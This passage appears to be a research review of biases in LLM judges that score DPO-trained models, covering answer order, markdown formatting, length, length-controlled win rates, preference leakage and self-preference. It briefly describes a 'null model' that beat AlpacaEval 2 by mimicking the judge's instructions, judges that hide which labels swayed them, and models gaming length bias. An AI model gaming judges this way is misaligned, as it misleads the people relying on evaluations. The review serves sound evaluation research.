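Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about order bias by showing two identical answers to five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge chose the two positions at rates within 4 percentage points of each other, a bias Soumik calls negligible. However, a judge can easily recognise identical answers and call a tie. Order still affected verdicts on 400 pairs of different answers from MT-Bench. When Soumik kept a verdict only if it stayed the same after the answers were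 swapped, and otherwise recorded a tie, ties rose from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 17% for Llama.

Answer order may sway people too. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the first answer in 58% to 64% of the pairs where they had a preference, on every criterion except safety. The better models may have come first more often. But if this was order bias, it inflated the annotators' measured agreement with judges that also favour the first answer.

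Swapping the order of the answers can't correct a judge's bias towards features of the answers themselves. A judge biased towards long answers, bullet points or text from a related model will favour the same answer in both positions, so its verdicts will look consistent.

### Formatting

To isolate formatting, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge compared 50 such pairs, on topics from mathematics to creative writing, in both orders. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it is 0 for a neutral judge and 1 for one that always chooses markdown.

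| Judge | Style bias | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose markdown in the human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

If two models always gave answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in prose, a judge with a style bias of 0.76 would give the markdown model a win rate of 88%, counting ties as half a win. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate would be 55%. Real answers also differ in content, so formatting should usually matter less than this, but it could easily decide close comparisons.

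Judges may be right to prefer markdown, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. To check whether people share the preference, Soumik and a second annotator chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They chose markdown 57% of the time, far less often than four of the five judges did. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the formatting made little difference to them. The sample is very small, and it doesn't show whether people like markdown more in mathematical answers, where most judges preferred it most strongly. Still, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 57% and Gemini Pro's 97%.

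People are sometimes more impressed by presentation than LLM judges are. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected people's votes on pairs of complete data-analysis reports and had three LLM judges evaluate 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0 percentage points more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3 points more often. The judges put more weight on validation and statistical support. If the figures were mostly decoration, the judges may have evaluated the reports better, but their verdicts would still be a poor estimate of what users prefer.

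### Which remedies worked

Soumik compared several ways to improve a judge without retraining it. One was the swap described above, with a tie recorded whenever the two verdicts differed. Another told the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. A combined method had the judge reason step by step, score the answers on five criteria, and judge each pair in both orders.

The next table shows how often each judge gave the correct label. On MT-Bench, the correct label is the human vote, which can be a tie. On LLMBar, it is the answer that is clearly better. The other answer has superficially appealing features meant to mislead the judge, so LLMBar directly tests whether a judge prefers style to substance.

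| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
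| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

The combined method did best on MT-Bench for three judges and made no real difference for the other two. Some of Gemini Flash's gain probably came from calling more ties. People called a tie on 24% of the pairs, while Flash did so on 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude called half as many with the combined method.

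With the plain prompt, judges failed to pick the better answer in 17% to 34% of LLMBar pairs. Reasoning before answering helped four of the five judges, Claude most. Judging each pair in both orders lowered every score, and Soumik advises against it on such data. But much of that drop comes from the scoring. LLMBar has no ties, so a judge gets no credit for a pair if it picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other. Counting each of these flips as half a correct answer, as win rates often do, should remove most of the loss.

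The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but also raised its style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini Pro's bias was almost unchanged, at 0.74. Reasoning alone reduced the bias to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and 0.49 for Claude, both of which are still strong preferences for markdown. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither. Removing the formatting would presumably work better than an instruction, but it would also remove any real benefit the formatting gives the reader.

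Mikhailov and colleagues found less benefit from reasoning. Asking for an explanation before each verdict did not change average agreement with annotators among the nine judges that most reliably gave usable verdicts. Agreement fell when the judges evaluated each criterion separately. Their explanations were short, and may help less than the step-by-step analysis that Soumik required.

### Wrong answers that win

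Rafailov and colleagues give an example of a judge rewarding the wrong answer. An HH-RLHF prompt asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen answer was just "11". GPT-4, the judge, picked "11" and called it direct and accurate.

A judge's explanation may not reveal why it chose an answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave judges pairs of answers to general questions and added a label to each answer. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% when the labels were reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 58% to 42%. GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as from an unknown source. Neither judge mentioned the labels in its explanations, citing qualities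 such as clarity and completeness instead.

Win-rate tests don't normally include such labels, so this bias shouldn't affect them. The judge's silence about the labels matters more, because researchers can't rule out a bias by reading a judge's reasons. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, the judge wrote its reason after its verdict, so the reason could only justify a choice already made. But Mikhailov and colleagues found something similar when they asked for the explanation first. In 87% of cases where a judge disagreed with the annotator, people who read only the judge's explanation could tell which verdict it had given. The explanations supported the verdicts well, whether or not the annotator agreed with those verdicts.

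An answer can win an LLM judge's comparison without addressing the prompt. In 2024, researchers built a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question, and it achieved a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than the leading models of the time. The reply imitated the structure of the judge's instructions in order to disrupt the comparison. This was a deliberate attack, and an ordinary DPO model is unlikely to produce such text by accident. The win rate alone would not have exposed the attack, but anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed it immediately.

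## How does answer length affect the win rates of DPO models?

DPO often makes a model's answers longer, and most LLM judges favour longer answers. Some of the gain in win rate after DPO could therefore come from length alone. Researchers have tried to address this by penalising length during training and by correcting win rates for length afterwards.

### How DPO lengthens answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR. Chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in Reddit TL;DR. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. On HH-RLHF, the answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch.

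Answers were longer when beta was lower. This fits the formula for DPO's optimum, which takes the ratio of an answer's probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected ones and raises it to the power of 1/beta, so a lower beta magnifies small differences more. Suppose that long answers make up 52% of the chosen answers, 48% of the rejected ones and half of what the reference model writes. At the optimum, the trained model would write a long answer 58% of the time with a beta of 0.5, 83% with 0.1 and 96% with 0.05. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it can still turn a slight preference for length in the data into a strong one.

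Park and colleagues conclude instead that the length bias appears mainly on text unlike the training data. They found that a DPO model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers the model had written itself.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. The implicit reward sums, over all tokens, the log ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. When a model samples its own text, it tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does, so the log ratios are positive on average and their sum tends to grow with length. Scoring long and short answers from an unrelated model would be a better test.

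DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, used 3,200 pairs from Open Assistant, in which the chosen answer was longer more often than shorter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 303 words per answer before training and 308 after. Llama-2-70B-Chat's average fell from 296 to 218, perhaps because SFT on the dataset's answers came before DPO.

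### A length penalty in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues built a penalty into the objective from which DPO derives. Besides penalising distance from the reference model, they subtracted a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for each token of the answer. With $|y|$ for the answer's length, the best possible model becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\left(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\right)/\beta}$$

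Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As in ordinary DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt. The loss of a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The equations printed in the paper have a minus sign before the length term, which would encourage longer answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports having to reverse the sign.

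The penalty makes the model learn less from pairs where the longer reply won, since length could explain the preference, and more from pairs where the shorter reply won. In the raspberry example, the implicit rewards differ by 0.6 and the pair has a weight of 0.035 in the training step. If the chosen reply were 20 tokens longer than the rejected one and $\alpha$ were 0.01, the length term would add 0.2 and the weight would fall to 0.031. If the chosen reply were 20 tokens shorter, the weight would rise to 0.040.

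With the penalty, the models' answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the dataset's chosen answers. The penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH-RLHF and lowered it slightly on Reddit TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. With so few comparisons, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a modest effect. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so if much shorter answers win about as often, they are probably better in other ways.

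Park and colleagues also report win-rate improvements of close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit TL;DR. These figures compare penalised models trained at a low beta with unpenalised models trained at a beta of 0.5, whose answers had the same average length. A high beta also keeps answers short, but by limiting every kind of change from the reference model. The penalty let the model move further from the reference model without writing longer answers.

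On HH-RLHF, standard DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data. After that, only the length of its answers and its distance from the reference model kept growing. The model trained with a length penalty improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which the judge rates higher, and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

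The results were less encouraging on a larger model, Llama-2-70B, where a length penalty shortened the answers but didn't clearly improve them. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, ordinary DPO gave answers averaging 211 words and a length-controlled win rate of 13.1%. A penalty of 0.1 cut the average to 187 words and gave a win rate of 13.6%, while a penalty of 0.01 gave 204 words and 11.3%.

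### Do judges favour length more than people do?

People also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge that often picks the longer answer may be agreeing with them. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore measured how often judges and people favoured the longer answer on the same pairs in their seven-language benchmark. Counting a tie as half, the twelve judges favoured it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. The table shows the difference between judge and people, in percentage points, for eight of the judges. The first two columns average over all five criteria, and the third covers overall quality in all languages.

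| Judge | All languages | English | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 | +10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +9.9 | +10.8 | +8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 | +5.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | +3.3 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | +5.0 | −5.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 | −5.3 |

Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did. The exceptions, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, are not necessarily better judges. On about half of the pairs, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same position even after the answers were swapped, so on those pairs it picked the longer answer exactly half of the time, which is less often than people do. GPT-5, a strong judge, favoured longer answers less than people did in English but more in five of the other six languages.

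When rating overall quality, LLM judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally often if the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the LLM judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as the dataset's chosen answers, so LLM-judged comparisons of such models may be among the least reliable.

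Some of the difference comes from ties. When people called a tie and the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Judges may have been using length to choose between answers that people found equally good.

Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer answers also differ in content, so their results don't isolate the effect of length. Adding filler to an answer doesn't fully solve this, because, as Soumik notes, a judge may react to the quality of the filler. Still, judges commonly favour longer answers. Those in *Play Favorites* (2025) gave them higher scores, and *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken conversation, reports a length bias of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people.

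### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the correction behind AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. For each prompt $x$, a logistic regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's:

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

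The first term, $\theta$, is the tested model's general strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo. In the second term, $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off towards 1, so lengthening an already long answer has little further effect. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for GPT-4 Turbo relative to other models, and $\psi$ measures how much this matters for the tested model.

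The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit one regression to all models on the leaderboard to estimate $\gamma_x$ for each of the 805 prompts.
2. Keep those values fixed and estimate $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from the judge's verdicts on the tested model.
3. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the win probability for every prompt.
4. Average these probabilities.

An invented example with three prompts shows the effect. Here $\theta$ is −0.5 and $\phi$ is 1, and the length differences are in standard deviations.

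| Prompt | Length difference | Length term | Prompt term | Win probability | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.4 | 66% | 48% |
| 2 | +2 | +0.96 | 0 | 61% | 38% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 29% | 29% |
| Average | | | | 52% | 38% |

The model appears slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo before the length correction and clearly worse after it. The third prompt's probability doesn't change, because its two answers are the same length.

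To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table compares these answers with the models' normal ones.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
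| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% (41 points) depending on one sentence added to the prompt, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% (10 points). Length control worked even better for Mixtral, but it only reduced Claude 2.1's range from 15 points to 12 and the older GPT-4's from 14 to 12. Some of the remaining differences may be justified, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

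The correction changed the order of the leaderboard. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, which was scored on the best of 16 sampled answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues say such changes are consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

Correcting for length can change whether training appears to have helped a model. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, SFT and DPO lowered Llama-2-70B-Chat's raw win rate from 14.7% to 12.6% but raised its length-controlled win rate from 13.9% to 23.3%. Training also made the model's answers about a quarter shorter.

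Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is modest evidence that it brings the judge's rankings closer to people's, since the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

### Limits of the correction

Longer answers are sometimes better. A worked solution to a mathematics problem, for example, is more likely to be right than a bare answer. If a model writes more on the prompts where it has more to say, the regression treats part of the resulting advantage as an effect of length and removes it. The correction also sets the whole effect of length to zero, although people prefer longer answers too. A correction meant to predict people's choices would remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeds people's.

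The correction could also be too small for some DPO models. If a model's answers were much longer than GPT-4 Turbo's on every prompt, the length term would hardly vary, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. Dubois and colleagues also discourage large values of $\phi$, so the regression would probably attribute most of that effect to strength.

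They discouraged large values of $\phi$ because someone could otherwise inflate a model's controlled win rate by cutting its weak answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. Discouraging large values of $\phi$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

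*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits. The same model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Differences between preference datasets are often no larger than this six-point range.

The paper argues that many prompts have no single correct length. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and the tested model's answer is compared against that same answer. A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically, so it can't gain by writing more than its opponent.

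The researchers also created training pairs with length limits. If the chosen answer was longer, they made one copy of the pair with a limit that both answers met, and another with a limit that only the shorter answer met. In the second copy, they swapped the labels so that the shorter answer became the chosen one. After DPO on the original and new pairs, Llama-2-70B broke the limit on 7.1% of prompts, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO. Its win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%.

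Nearly all of this gain came from obeying the length limit. Ordinary DPO stayed within it on 34.2% of prompts and won 13% of those comparisons, while the new training stayed within it on 92.9% and won 15%. The two win rates cover different sets of prompts, so they compare quality only roughly. Win rates on this benchmark should still be reported with the violation rate.

Controlling for length does not control for other features of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's rankings. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, a one-standard-deviation lead in length would give an answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, while the same lead in lists would give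 it a 51% chance.

Formatting affected some models' ranks even after controlling for length. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, but controlling for formatting as well moved it to 10th. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th with the length control and to 18th with both. These ranks come from human votes, and an LLM judge with a strong preference for markdown could give formatting more weight than the human voters did. LMArena, as the site was later called, also introduced a control for emotional tone after noticing that newer models wrote more expressively.

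### How benchmarks control for length in 2025 and 2026

LLM-judge benchmarks have no common standard. Many studies of preference data, including those by Pan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, still report AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. Others apply its length-control regression to their own tests, as *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for personalised answers.

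Some researchers only check whether length seems to matter. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between answer length and the judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the task, but the extra length did not earn higher scores. These results make a large length bias less likely but don't rule one out, since a biased judge could give a long, poor answer and a short, good one the same score.

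Leaderboards based on human votes control for more than length. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, markdown and how long an answer takes to load. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, added two more controls in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

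Arena has also found that a style correction may not suit every task. In August 2025, it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for ranking models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. The effect of style may also differ between preference datasets. Users may value length in answers to forum questions but not in summaries, so a length effect estimated on AlpacaEval's prompts may not hold for either. Researchers who compare win rates across datasets would need to fit the length term separately for each one and report average answer lengths.

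## Do judges favour models trained on data from their own model family?

In research on preference data, GPT-4 often both labels the training data and judges the trained models. It labelled UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 judge models trained on those labels in AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If GPT-4 favours certain kinds of answer, a model trained on its labels can learn to produce them and then get a higher win rate from GPT-4 than its answers deserve. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name and measured it.

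Judges may also favour answers they wrote themselves, a bias called self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the comparison answers for AlpacaEval 2, so self-preference would lower every other model's win rate. Leakage would instead raise the win rates of models trained on GPT-4's data.

### A score for preference leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then used SFT to train a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pre-trained versions of these student models, so no earlier instruction tuning could bring in another model's style. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

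The leakage score compares the verdicts of two judges, A and B, on their two students. Let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate that judge A gives student A, and $w_{AB}$ the win rate that judge B gives student A. With $m_A$ for the mean of these two, and the same notation for student B,

$$\text{leakage score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA} - m_A}{m_A} + \frac{w_{BB} - m_B}{m_B}\right)$$

Suppose judge A gives student A a 60% win rate against student B, and judge B gives it 45%. The mean is 52.5%, and judge A's figure exceeds it by 7.5 points, or 14.3% of the mean. If there are no ties, student B gets 55% from judge B and 40% from judge A. The mean is 47.5%, and judge B's figure exceeds it by 7.5 points, or 15.8% of the mean. The leakage score is the average of the two percentages, about 15%.

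When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give the same student. If both judges are equally biased, each inflates its own student's win rate by half the gap, or 7.5 points in this example. But the score would be the same if judge B were neutral and judge A's bias accounted for all 15 points.

### Which pairs of models leaked

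The table gives Li and colleagues' leakage scores in per cent, including those from a later extension to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators and judges | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
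| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Leakage of this size can change which model wins. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%.

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score, while Llama's scores with GPT-4o and Claude are close to zero. A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are neutral, because if GPT-4o and Llama write in similar styles, each may favour both students about equally. Llama might then be a poor independent judge of a model trained on GPT-4o's answers. Three annotators also compared the students' answers on 100 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students the most of any judge, and Llama favoured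 its own the least.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Repeated runs gave nearly the same leakage scores, but rewording the judges' instructions moved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. Leakage also appeared in students of all sizes. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, leakage scores for 13 students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters ranged from 23% to 35%, and tended to be higher for smaller students.

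Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

| Who wrote the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| A student of the judge, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| A student of the judge, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
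| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| A distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Whatever the judges favoured was almost fully preserved when a second model was trained on the first model's answers. A developer could therefore introduce leakage unknowingly by training on answers from an open model that had itself learned from GPT-4o. The low leakage score for the more distantly related judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, is harder to interpret because they are also weaker judges, and a stronger order bias would by itself lower the score.

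Mixing the judge's answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models reduced leakage but didn't remove it. Li and colleagues found that the score rose with the share of the judge's answers in the data, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

### Leakage through labels

The mean leakage score was 5.2% with DPO (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2) and 23.6% with SFT. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, citing earlier findings that training on pairs leads to less memorisation than SFT.

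However, the two experiments also used different data. In the SFT experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the answers that the students imitated. In the DPO experiment, Mistral first went through SFT on instruction data described as human-written, then wrote two answers of its own to each UltraFeedback prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini only marked which of the two was better, so each label gave the student a single choice, whereas a written answer shows it hundreds of choices of wording, structure and formatting. This difference could explain the whole drop.

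Two more runs would separate the explanations. One would use SFT on the Mistral answers that GPT-4o preferred, and the other would use DPO with GPT-4o's answers as chosen and Mistral's as rejected. The DPO run might well leak more than SFT, since the experiment with bold headings showed that DPO can exaggerate a difference in style between chosen and rejected answers.

The bias appears small for a model trained on GPT-4's labels alone. A score of 5.2% corresponds to about 2.6 points of win rate if both judges are equally biased. AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is a close relative of the GPT-4 version that labelled UltraFeedback. In the SFT experiments, replacing the judge with a close relative cut leakage by about 60%. If the same proportion applied to DPO, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate would be inflated by about one point. This estimate is rough because the DPO result comes from one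 student model and one pair of judges.

GPT-4 both labelled the answers in UltraFeedback and wrote some of them. It answered about a quarter of the prompts if every model was drawn equally often, and its answers were probably often the chosen ones. Leakage can also enter before DPO. Zephyr, for example, went through SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5. Preference datasets tested on the same SFT model share this leakage, but it can distort comparisons between models with different SFT data.

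*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that training on labels from the judge's model family doesn't always raise a model's score. The researchers labelled the same answers in two ways, by GPT-4o's preference and by always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse on AlpacaEval 2, even though the benchmark's judge also belongs to the GPT-4 family. Its answers were about 200 characters longer on average, and the researchers suspect that the benchmark's length correction penalised them. GPT-4o's labels may thus have passed on a bias towards length that the benchmark was designed to remove.

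### What the judges respond to

Recognition doesn't seem to be why judges favour models trained on their data. Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from a model trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Random guessing would score 50%. Llama's score is so far below that level that it may have detected a real difference between the answers but attributed it to the wrong model.

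The students' answers differ consistently depending on their teacher, in ways that could influence a judge's verdict. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to classify the answers, identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from in 82.4% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. This doesn't show that BERT is better than the judges at detecting the differences, because only BERT had seen labelled examples.

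To find out which differences matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers before they were judged, removing one kind of feature at a time but keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge for this test.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Formatting removed | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
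| Wording changed | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Removing style or formatting nearly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, but lowered it by less than a quarter between Llama and Gemini. Some of the reduction may come from the rewriting, since passing every answer through the same model makes the answers more alike. The remaining leakage could come from content, such as which points an answer covers, or from style that the rewriting missed. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, which is consistent with judges favouring related models most when neither answer is plainly wrong.

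### Do judges prefer their own answers because these are better?

A strong model that picks its own answer may simply be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. In mathematics comparisons with only one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

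That 86% may not be self-preference, because a judge that got a problem wrong may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being better than the correct one, and gave other models' wrong answers 34%. Only the 20-point difference can count as self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 33% and other models' about 38%.

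Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On AlpacaEval prompts, it was 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B and 11.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, but about zero for the smallest Qwen models. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three other LLMs decided which answers were worse, and any bias they shared would affect the result.

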